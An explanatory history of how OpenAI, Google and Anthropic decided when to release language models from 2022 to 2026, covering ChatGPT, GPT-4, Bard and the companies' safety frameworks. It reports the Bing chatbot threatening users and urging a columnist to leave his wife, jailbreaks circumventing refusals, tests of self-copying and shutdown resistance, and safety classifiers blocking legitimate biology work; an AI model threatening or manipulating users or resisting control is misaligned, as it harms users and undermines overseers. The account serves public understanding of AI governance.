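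In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its API. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described this as the first use in OpenAI's product of its alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. OpenAI wrote in a 2022 account of its lessons that the work had begun with long-term alignment problems in mind, not customers. Yet developers overwhelmingly preferred the new models. Training the largest one also took only 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, under 2% of the 3,640 used for the original GPT-3. OpenAI concluded that safety research could make a better product with little extra computing.

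Whether that is true depends on what counts as safety. Following instructions is close to what customers mean by a good product, so it is unsurprising that they liked InstructGPT. The improvements in preventing harm were smaller. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when researchers told it to be respectful, but no fewer without that instruction. It was also no less biased. When researchers asked for toxic text, it produced much more than GPT-3 did, because it was better at following instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the models followed most instructions even if that could cause harm.

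Refusing some requests can also make a model safer, but the users it refuses may not prefer it. OpenAI recognised that safety and profit could conflict. For example, more powerful systems might need longer evaluation before release, which would delay income, and automated copywriting could benefit the person who uses it but be bad for everyone who has to read the results.

Commercial pressure later limited what OpenAI could learn from its API. In March 2023, at developers' request, it stopped using API data to improve its models unless the customer opted in. By then it had a much larger supply of conversations from ChatGPT.

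### ChatGPT as a research preview

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free website. It had made the chatbot by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 with the InstructGPT method and some additional conversations. Developers had already been able to use GPT-3.5, an updated GPT-3, for months. Heaven (2023) interviewed four of the people who made ChatGPT for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*. They had thought of it as a "research preview", partly a way to collect feedback on its flaws. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, said it did not perform much differently from earlier models on standard benchmarks and was mainly easier to use.

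Many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not notice ChatGPT's launch, according to a press account quoted by Willison (2023). Some who did notice bet on how many people would try it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT reached a million users within five days. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) reported that, by some estimates, it had 100 million in January.

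OpenAI had prepared for the release much as it had for earlier models. Its staff and some outside groups tried to make ChatGPT misbehave, and trusted users tested early versions. These testers found unwanted outputs, but Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that GPT-3.5 produced all of them too. The team's biggest worry was that ChatGPT made things up. Schulman said the team thought ChatGPT "should be good to go" if it was more factual and safer than models already available, and their limited evaluations suggested that it was.

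OpenAI had used the same kind of comparison for the final release of GPT-2. Such a comparison is reasonable if people use the new model as they used the old one, but people used ChatGPT differently. Until a few weeks earlier, OpenAI had reviewed the products through which most people used its models. ChatGPT let anyone ask for almost anything, and OpenAI had described this sort of open-ended application in 2020 as especially susceptible to misuse. However, ChatGPT had been trained to refuse many requests, and OpenAI could change it at any time.

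The launch taught the team less about new kinds of failure than one might expect from the argument for early release. In the first weeks they collected the worst examples users had found, many of them jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals). Agarwal said jailbreaks had not been very surprising, and Jan Leike, who led the alignment team, said they knew about them before the release. The team still got many more examples to add to ChatGPT's training and tests. Schulman had underestimated how much people would care about the chatbot's politics, and said better choices of training data could have reduced the problem.

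ChatGPT's popularity was the greatest surprise. Leike said the team did not understand it, and pointed out that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year. OpenAI had spent more than two years studying how developers used its technology without learning how the public would react to a simple chat window. This supports its claim that some effects only appear in use, but it also means OpenAI released ChatGPT without predicting its most important consequence.

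### GPT-4's tests and the Bing chatbot

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. The GPT-4 system card, a report on the model's risks and safeguards, describes eight months of safety research, risk assessment and revision before the launch. OpenAI asked more than 50 outside experts, in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk, to look for dangerous behaviour, and used their findings to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. It reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer requests for prohibited content. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help, and found it ineffective at doing so.

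That was far more preparation than ChatGPT had received, but the Alignment Research Center tested only versions earlier than the one OpenAI released, and could not fine-tune them to see what more they could do. Some jailbreaks still worked at launch. OpenAI also disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4's design, so other researchers had to judge the model mostly from its answers.

Some people used GPT-4 before OpenAI announced it. On 7 February 2023 Microsoft, which had by then agreed to invest billions more in OpenAI, introduced a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. Microsoft described the underlying model only as a next-generation OpenAI model customised for search, and confirmed in March that it was GPT-4.

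Within days, users were posting conversations in which the chatbot insulted or threatened them. It told New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft found that the chatbot could become repetitive or lose its intended tone in conversations of 15 or more questions. On 17 February it limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 a day.

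Microsoft had customised GPT-4 and built the Bing product around it, so Bing's behaviour does not prove that OpenAI's testing was careless. But a test covers only the conditions the testers try, so asking one question at a time won't reveal a fault that appears in the fifteenth answer. Nor could OpenAI's tests of its own version show how Microsoft's would behave. The harm was slight, and Microsoft could reduce it within days because the chatbot ran on its own servers. Learning by deployment worked here much as its supporters say it should, although the users had not been told that they were trying an unreleased model.

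### "Planning for AGI and beyond"

OpenAI published "Planning for AGI and beyond" in February 2023, between the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The essay is the fullest statement from the period of why the company released its models early. OpenAI believed that AGI could bring great benefits and also "grievous harm", and that developers had to avoid having only one chance to get it right. Releasing weaker systems first would give people and governments time to see what the systems did, adapt the economy and write rules while mistakes would still do little damage. The company thought a plan made without this experience was likely to be wrong, because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far.

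OpenAI also wrote in the essay that the balance between the benefits and harms of release "could shift", in which case it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment. The possible harms it named were helping malicious people, disrupting society and the economy, and accelerating an unsafe race. It expected to become more cautious as its systems came closer to AGI. It also wanted independent audits before releases, and thought that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for training.

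In the essay, OpenAI did not say how it would measure the harms, how large they would have to be to shift the balance, or who would decide that it had shifted. It had also left these details out of its plan for GPT-2. The essay did point to OpenAI's corporate structure, which capped investors' returns and let a non-profit override commercial interests. That structure could make it easier for OpenAI to stop, but only if somebody had already decided that it should.

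### Whether ChatGPT sped up a race

OpenAI's critics accepted that it had learned from ChatGPT but thought the launch had left everyone less time to prepare for dangerous systems. ChatGPT showed investors and rival companies how many people wanted a chatbot. Within three months, Heaven described a "gold rush" around language models, and Google, which had kept its own chatbots inside the company, hurried to release one. If such a race brings dangerous systems forward by more time than the launch saves in safety research, developers end up with less time overall. A race also weakens the case for gradual release, because it makes it harder for society to adapt step by step.

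In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter making a version of this argument. The signatories described AI developers as caught in a race they could not control, and asked them to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They quoted OpenAI's remark that independent review before training might become important "at some point", and said that point had come. Altman agreed in April that caution was important, but said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed.

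OpenAI also replied with its usual, more general argument against waiting, that the public should not first encounter AI when it is already much stronger. This is a good argument against secrecy, but it does not show that OpenAI had to release ChatGPT in 2022, since the public could have encountered a similar chatbot a year later. In 2022 Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, had a chatbot called Claude and decided not to release it. Perhaps another company would soon have started the same rush. A quieter launch would probably not have prevented the rush, because the underlying technology was already on sale and OpenAI had launched ChatGPT with little publicity.

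When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the highest bet in the office was that it would reach 100,000 users, so it is hard to blame the company for failing to foresee the race that followed. By March 2023, it knew that a launch could set off a race. According to the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI had asked expert forecasters how the timing and publicity of GPT-4's release would affect the speed of AI development elsewhere. They predicted that either waiting another six months or announcing the model more quietly would reduce the acceleration. OpenAI cited the risk of a race as one reason it had spent eight months on safety work before the launch, but it did not delay the release by another six months. Two weeks before releasing GPT-4, it had also begun selling developers the model behind ChatGPT at a tenth of the price of its existing GPT-3.5 models.

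## Google: chatbots kept inside, then released after ChatGPT (2021–2023)

Google announced a chatbot called Meena in January 2020, almost three years before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, but did not let the public use it. It also held back a stronger chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 and an image generator, Imagen, in 2022. In February 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Google announced a public chatbot that ran on LaMDA. Google had mostly cited safety as its reason for holding the earlier systems back, which raises the question of what it had learned about safety in the meantime.

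### Meena and LaMDA

Google trained Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. Meena averaged 79% across the two measures, compared with 86% for humans and 56% for the best of the older chatbots.

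Adiwardana and Luong (2020) announced Google's chatbot Meena in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*. They wrote that Google was not releasing a demonstration because of the challenges of safety and bias, though they thought it might release the model itself within months. A filter removed potentially toxic replies, but the researchers gave no measurements of safety or bias and had scored Meena only on whether its replies made sense and were specific. Outsiders therefore could not tell what safety and bias results would have satisfied Google.

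Google's paper *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes how the model, which had up to 137 billion parameters, drafted several replies, removed those it rated unsafe, and ranked the rest for quality. It could also check facts with a search tool and revise its reply. Making the model larger improved its conversation but did much less for its safety or its "groundedness", the share of its factual replies that authoritative sources supported. Training on human ratings improved both safety and groundedness, though they stayed below human level.

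LaMDA still had considerable faults. When it played Mount Everest to teach people about the mountain, about 30% of its responses contained facts that the researchers could not trace to a known source. People who tried to provoke harmful replies mostly found common problems and missed rare ones. Google called its safety metric "very early work" in the accompanying post, Google Research's *LaMDA* (2022). Thoppilan and colleagues did not announce a decision to withhold LaMDA, but they wrote that this version was not final.

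A March 2023 Wall Street Journal article, republished by Fox Business as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, describes the argument inside the company. Two of the chatbot's developers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, wanted Google to give outside researchers access, build the chatbot into Google Assistant and offer a public demo. Executives repeatedly turned them down, at least once because the chatbot did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. Both men left in late 2021 and founded a chatbot company, Character Technologies.

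Current and former employees said executives also worried about Google's reputation and its search advertising, which brought in most of parent company Alphabet's nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022. Google had already been through several public disputes over AI. In 2020 Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher at Google, said the company had fired her over a paper on the risks of language models. Google denied firing her and called the research insufficiently rigorous. In 2022 it fired Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had claimed that LaMDA was sentient and published conversations with it.

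Lemoine said Google had considered releasing a version of LaMDA in May 2022 but decided against it when his claims caused controversy among staff. If he is right, Google came close to a release six months before ChatGPT and stopped for a reason largely unrelated to any measured danger. But Lemoine was in a dispute with the company, and the article gives no other source for his account.

### Imagen

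Imagen is a Google model that generates images from written descriptions. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan et al., 2022) reported that people preferred its images to those of OpenAI's DALL-E 2. The paper also gave Google's most detailed reasons for withholding a model.

The researchers feared that people would use image generators for harassment and misinformation, and they worried about Imagen's training data. Some of it came from LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images in which an outside audit had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. In the researchers' own small tests, Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes. It was also worse at drawing people than other subjects. Raters comparing an Imagen picture with a real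 photograph chose Imagen's as the more realistic about 39% of the time, but about 44% when pictures of people were excluded.

Readers could look up the audit and infer from the reasons given what Google would have to fix before a release. Saharia and colleagues planned further work on measuring bias and on a way to allow outside scrutiny without unrestricted access. But three months later Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, which was also trained on LAION data.

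### AI Test Kitchen

Google did allow a small public trial of LaMDA through an app called AI Test Kitchen, which its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, introduced in May 2022. He said that "to make progress, we need people to experience the technology and provide feedback", BigDATAwire reported. His reasoning, given six months before ChatGPT's release, was close to OpenAI's argument for learning by deployment.

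The app offered three narrow demonstrations instead of an open chatbot. In one, a user entered a goal, such as planting a vegetable garden, and LaMDA broke it into steps. Another let people chat with LaMDA about dogs. Users could rate each reply as nice, offensive, off topic or untrue. Warkentin (2022), a Google product manager, wrote that the company would use the ratings to improve future products.

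Employees tried the app first, and Google said they had reduced inaccurate or offensive responses, according to Android Central's *Google's AI Test Kitchen lets you teach its AI better conversational skills*. Testers assigned to attack the model still found "additional harmful, yet subtle, outputs", according to ZDNet's *Google opens up its experimental AI chatbot for public testing*. Members of the public had to register and wait for access. Google started with small groups in the United States and opened registration in New Zealand in October (Google, 2022).

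This was a cautious way to collect evidence about the faults Google already knew of. But Google could learn little about how people would use a chatbot that answered almost anything, because the app didn't let them try one.

### Reputational risk and a "code red"

Two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, Google employees asked at a company meeting whether Google had missed an opportunity, given that it had already had LaMDA for a while. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, replied that the company faced much more "reputational risk" than a start-up if it gave people wrong information, and had to move "more conservatively than a small startup". Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast* quotes these remarks from a CNBC report. Dean also told staff that Google was "absolutely looking to get these things out into real products", according to Entrepreneur.

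A company's reputation depends partly on the harm it causes. Google has billions of users who expect correct answers, so a false answer from Google could mislead more people than one from a small company. But reputation also depends on newspapers, investors and advertisers, and a company can protect it without making anyone safer. Google's researchers had written about bias, misuse and unreliable training data, whereas Dean stressed how mistakes would hurt Google.

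Google's management declared a "code red" over ChatGPT, Tabahriti reported in *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback*. The founders, who had spent little time at the company since 2019, reviewed its AI strategy in several meetings in December 2022. A New York Times report reprinted by the Deccan Herald described ChatGPT as possibly the first notable threat in decades to Google's $149 billion search business.

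The newspaper had also seen an internal presentation on how Google would speed up. According to the Khaleej Times reprint of the report, a programme called "Green Lane" pushed the employees who check that technology is fair and ethical to approve AI products faster. Google also planned to find ways for the teams developing AI to review their own work, and to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept in a release.

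When a company decides whether to release a model, it compares its estimate of the risk with the most risk it will accept. Safety research changes the estimate, but in the presentation Google proposed to "recalibrate" the limit. This very likely meant raising it, since the plan was to approve products faster.

### The launch of Bard

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented its new version of Bing. Bard ran on a smaller version of LaMDA, and Google first released it to selected testers. Pichai said the smaller model needed much less computing power, so Google could offer it to more people and collect more feedback.

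In an advertisement, Bard suggested telling a nine-year-old that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Astronomers using another telescope had done that in 2004. Reuters reported the error on 8 February, and Alphabet's shares fell by nearly 8% that day, cutting the company's market value by about $100 billion.

The error probably does not explain the whole fall, because investors were also reacting to Microsoft's presentation and to an event Google held in Paris the same day. But Google did not check the answer in its own advertisement, although it knew that its models could fail this way. Dean had warned about this kind of failure in December, and Thoppilan and colleagues had written a year earlier that such models make plausible statements that contradict established sources.

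Mollman (2023) reported that some employees found the episode "demoralizing" and questioned Pichai about Bard at a meeting on 2 March. On 21 March Google opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain through a waiting list. A week later, the technology journalist Casey Newton said on the podcast Hard Fork that the early reviews "were not amazing".

In April, Bloomberg reported that some employees who tested Bard before its launch had asked Google not to release it, and one had called it a "pathological liar". Members of Google's AI governance team had judged that Bard was not ready. According to people familiar with the matter, the team's leader, Jen Gennai, overruled them. Gennai replied that she had added to the list of risks and passed the list to senior managers, who approved a limited, experimental launch with safeguards.

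### What Google had learned before it released Bard

By February 2023, Google had some new evidence about releasing chatbots, much of it from OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, which Google could watch without risk to itself. Most of ChatGPT's users seemed willing to put up with its mistakes, which was useful to know for a company worried about its reputation. It was also reasonable to think that a second chatbot would add less harm than the first, since anyone who wanted to misuse one could already use ChatGPT.

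Google could also cite its own work. It told the Wall Street Journal that it had improved LaMDA's safety and accuracy over the years, and it had run internal tests for a year before opening AI Test Kitchen. It released Bard in stages and kept the model on its own servers.

These points are weaker than they look. A smaller model is not necessarily safer. Thoppilan and colleagues had found that safety improved slightly with size, and Google said it chose the smaller model because it needed less computing power. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager on Meena, said its developers had proposed a limited release in 2020 and that Google's leaders had rejected it on safety and fairness grounds. Google published no comparison showing that Bard had passed a test that Meena or LaMDA had failed. The only reported internal judgement on this, by Google's reviewers, was unfavourable.

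The dates suggest that competition prompted Google to release Bard. Google had known LaMDA's main faults since at least January 2022, and it announced Bard within ten weeks of ChatGPT's release and the day before another rival's launch. In the Wall Street Journal article, Google said that it often reassesses the conditions for releasing a product, and that because there was so much excitement, it wanted to give Bard to testers even if it wasn't perfect. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, Lemoine had told TheWrap in *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* that if ChatGPT ever became a real threat, Google would "bite the bullet and release LaMDA".

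Competition is therefore the best explanation for when Google released a chatbot and why it accepted more risk. It does not fully explain why Google released one at all. Google had begun to let the public try LaMDA in 2022 and had planned to widen access gradually, so it would probably have released an open chatbot eventually. Google learned from ChatGPT mostly about the public's demand for chatbots and tolerance of their flaws. It seems to have learned little in those ten weeks about the safety problems it had cited as reasons for waiting.

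Still, the release was not necessarily a mistake. The known harm from Bard was slight, and Google had lost two leading researchers and its head start by waiting. In 2024 it reportedly paid about $2.7 billion in a deal with Character that brought both researchers back.

### Google's later conduct

Competition also affected what Google published. In February 2023 Dean told researchers to hold back papers until Google had turned the work into products, according to *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, a Washington Post report from that May. A former Google researcher described this as a shift from "peacetime" to "wartime". In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, could delay "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Such rules can keep dangerous methods private, but they also make it harder for outsiders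 to check the company's work.

Google became more specific about safety. In May 2024 Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. The first version covered autonomy, biological security, cybersecurity and AI research. Google DeepMind aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of further training. Later versions added manipulation and the risk that a model might resist human control. Outsiders could now compare a test result with a published threshold, which they could not do with Meena. But in the February 2025 version, Google DeepMind wrote that whether it adopted the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

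That same month Sergey Brin told AI staff in a memo to stop "building nanny products" (The Verge, *Google's cofounder tells AI staff to stop 'building nanny products'*). In March Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its strongest model, without a model card, the document in which it reports a model's tests and limits. It published a short card about three weeks later. Google said that the release was experimental and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available.

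In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking commitments it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where developers promised to be open about their safety testing. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. But the complaint was largely about telling the public about the tests, which is a separate duty from doing them. Anyone with the Gemini app could use the model within days of its launch, so calling it experimental did little to reduce the public's need for that information.

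Google was more restrictive with Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September 2026 with limited initial access, as 9to5Google and Business Today reported. OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations four weeks earlier, so Google was following a rival's example. Its restriction of Argon is weak evidence that it would hold back a model if its competitors did not.

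## Written rules for when to stop: Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks (2022–2026)

Like Google, Anthropic had a working chatbot before ChatGPT appeared and kept it from the public, but for different reasons. In spring 2022 it trained the first version of Claude and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. In a March 2023 statement of its views on AI safety, Anthropic explained that it had held Claude back to avoid speeding up progress in AI capabilities, and that it was now willing to release it because the gap between Claude and the systems already public had narrowed. It opened Claude to customers on 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4.

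Anthropic held back its chatbot more because it worried about how other companies would react than because of what the chatbot would say. The rush that followed ChatGPT suggests this worry was justified, and Anthropic gave up the chance to be first by waiting. But its reason for waiting no longer applied once another company released a good chatbot, so its restraint could not have delayed the rush by much more than half a year.

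### The race to the top

Once Anthropic was selling Claude, it needed to explain how a company worried about a race could take part in one. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a careful company should try to succeed because competitors copy what succeeds. He calls this a "race to the top".

Safety research needs access to the most capable models, which take a lot of money to train. If a company takes expensive precautions and still wins customers, its competitors can no longer claim that such precautions are unaffordable. Lawmakers and the competitors' own staff and customers can then ask them to do the same. Amodei wrote in an October 2026 reply to a critic, reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, that these forces are "hugely more effective" when the careful company is at the frontier.

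Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to its own within a few months, although Google's took eight. Some companies also copied Anthropic's filters against requests about biological weapons. But a framework takes little effort to write, and a competitor that copies one might not stop if Anthropic did.

The theory also makes stopping harder for Anthropic. If a company has to be at the frontier to influence others, it loses that influence by pausing. It may also be unable to afford a pause. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases before its stock market listing that November, with $70.7 billion due within a year. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion. Amodei maintains that the company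 has shown "that it's possible to build carefully and succeed commercially". Under this theory, Anthropic can defend almost anything it does to keep up as good for safety, unless it has said in advance what it will not do.

### How the first Responsible Scaling Policy worked

Anthropic set such limits in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which it published on 19 September 2023. Language models were then mostly chat windows, and the policy was largely about dangers they did not yet pose. It had four steps:

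1. Anthropic defined levels of dangerous ability, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs) after the biosafety levels used in laboratories.
2. For each level, it set out the safeguards a model would need against misuse and against theft of its weights.
3. It tested its models every three months, and whenever effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better training methods) had grown fourfold.
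4. If a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training or hold back the release until they were.

Anthropic placed its models of the time at ASL-2. These models showed early signs of dangerous ability but gave a would-be attacker little information that a search engine could not provide. A model at ASL-3 would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or could act on its own to a limited degree. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about such models.

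The promise to stop was the most unusual part of Anthropic's policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. OpenAI's essay earlier that year set no such condition. But nobody outside Anthropic could enforce the promise. The company could rewrite the policy, and it reserved the right to loosen it if a reckless competitor went ahead.

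In its later account of the policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had also expected the thresholds to work as an alarm. If it found that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, it would add safeguards and use the evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. It knew it could probably not meet the strictest requirements alone, and hoped governments would be helping by the time it had to.

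Anthropic (2026) listed some small breaches from the first year in its log of changes to the policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late. In another area, it had not designed its tests to leave the required safety margin, which was meant to cover a further sixfold growth in effective computing power. Some tests also left out basic ways of improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step or make several attempts.

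The missing techniques mattered more than the delay, because a model that performs below its real ability in tests can seem safer than it is. Anthropic judged that the risk was low and began to track such gaps. It changed the rules to address the other two problems. In version 2 of the policy, published in October 2024, it extended the interval between tests to six months and acknowledged that it could not yet predict the margin with confidence.

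### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under the framework, OpenAI would rate each model's risk in four areas as low, medium, high or critical, both without and with safeguards. It would release a model only if the rating with safeguards was medium or lower, and would develop it further only if that rating was high or lower.

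In April 2025 OpenAI replaced this version:

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fields | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; model autonomy | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, Critical |
| Condition for release | Medium or lower with safeguards | A High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
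| Condition for further development | High or lower with safeguards | A Critical model needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI halts until it has specified them |

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and a Critical one opens an unprecedented route to such harm. OpenAI defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021, and Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. One sign of Critical self-improvement ability is that AI produces a generation of progress, such as from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that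 pace for several months. OpenAI first rated a model Critical in September 2026, when it gave GPT-6 Astra that rating.

OpenAI removed the two lower levels because they had played no part in its decisions. It also stopped tracking persuasion, the danger that had most worried it about GPT-2 and GPT-3. It said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, and that it would address the risk through its usage rules and investigations of influence operations. It moved nuclear and radiological threats, and a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, to a list for further research.

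Some of the changes reflected how quickly OpenAI was now releasing models. It would rely more on automated tests and occasionally check them with slower studies by experts. If OpenAI fine-tuned a model that was below the High level, the new version would ordinarily need no new safety measures unless OpenAI had reason to expect a significant increase in ability. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, advises on whether safeguards are good enough, but the company's leadership can reject its advice.

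The revision also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements in a field if a competitor releases a High or Critical system there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's and share information to show that they are stronger.

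The clause has some logic, because OpenAI stops fewer attackers by guarding its own model if they can already use an unguarded one. But if every developer adopts the same rule, the least careful company could set the standard for all of them. OpenAI's conditions slow this down, but OpenAI could meet the last one by being only slightly stricter than the company it considers reckless. The clause also makes a competitor's conduct a formal consideration in a document about how dangerous OpenAI's own models are.

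### Biological risk: two precautions without proof

Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. For earlier models, it had ruled out that they had crossed the threshold for helping people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. It could no longer rule this out for Claude Opus 4, though it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold. In one test of writing plans to acquire a biological weapon, people who could use Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet.

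On 17 July 2025 OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse websites and carry out tasks by itself. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated it as High as a precaution and turned on the safeguards for that level.

Both companies therefore treated uncertainty as a reason to act, as Bostrom had argued they should when the possible harm is irreversible. Their main safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate models that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. These classifiers also inconvenience ordinary users. In his October 2026 reply, Amodei wrote that biologists joke about how much Anthropic's classifiers block, and that competitors advertise their looser limits to win customers. He called this painful because biomedical research is a field the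 company particularly wants to serve.

But neither company had to stop, because each had its safeguards ready and released its model with them. Anthropic described the cost to its operations as reasonable. These decisions show that the companies would pay for filters and accept some lost sales, but not whether either would have kept a finished model off the market for months because the safeguards were not ready.

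### The laboratory trial of 2026

In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory biology. They gave 153 people with little experience harmless tasks that resembled steps in making a virus from its genetic material. Some could use mid-2025 AI models and the internet, and the rest had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

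Those percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. The trial had too few successes to measure AI's effect on completion with any precision. A 95% confidence interval runs from AI cutting the success rate by more than three-quarters to almost tripling it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks. For example, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6.

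The trial is relevant to Anthropic's and OpenAI's decisions because it used AI models from the same period, and both companies had set thresholds for help to people with basic training. It suggests that those models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. It also shows why a written test can mislead. A model could raise the score on Anthropic's test by supplying knowledge, but a person in a laboratory also needs practical skill and has to notice when something has gone wrong.

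A determined attacker might have more time than the participants, or some training, and would need to succeed only once. A group with an expert might benefit from AI quite differently. Neither company could have used the result, which appeared more than six months after the later of the two decisions. If the models were below the thresholds, the companies' users put up with some unnecessary refusals. Caution justified that modest inconvenience because nobody could then measure the risk well, so the trial does not make the decisions look like mistakes.

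It is much weaker evidence about later models. Anthropic had supported an extensive laboratory trial, which it did not name, and found the results ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available before such studies finished. In an October 2026 reply, Amodei wrote that the company had since seen "concerning results" in such trials and had blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons, but he gave no figures.

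### Version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with a complete rewrite. The promise not to train or release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards was gone. Anthropic now separated what it planned to do whatever its competitors did from what it thought the whole industry should do. The difference is clearest in the thresholds and measures of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the edition of July 2026:

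| What the AI can do | Anthropic's plan for itself | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections or better | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones | Apply such protections to more uses, and warn policymakers about the likeliest threats | The same argument for well-funded attackers, probably with much stronger security |
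| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Security research, close monitoring of its own AI development, alignment tests and outside review of its reports | A strong argument that neither state-backed attackers nor insiders, up to the chief executive, could use the AI to cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. It did commit to following them when it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. In April 2026 it clarified that it was still free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, as any company is without a policy.

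Two kinds of document partly replaced the old promise. Anthropic publishes safety goals with target dates in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades itself on them, but does not treat them as hard commitments. It also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, which describe what its models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe and how well its safeguards work. Outside experts must review these reports in certain circumstances.

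Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, the thresholds were much vaguer than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high either. Second, governments had moved slowly, and American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Third, no company could meet the highest requirements on its own. RAND, a research organisation, had said that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

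These reasons rested on an argument about competition. If one developer pauses and the others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The world could then be less safe than if nobody had paused. The argument is serious, but it depends on how far behind the others are and whether any of them would pause too. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation had not yet arisen.

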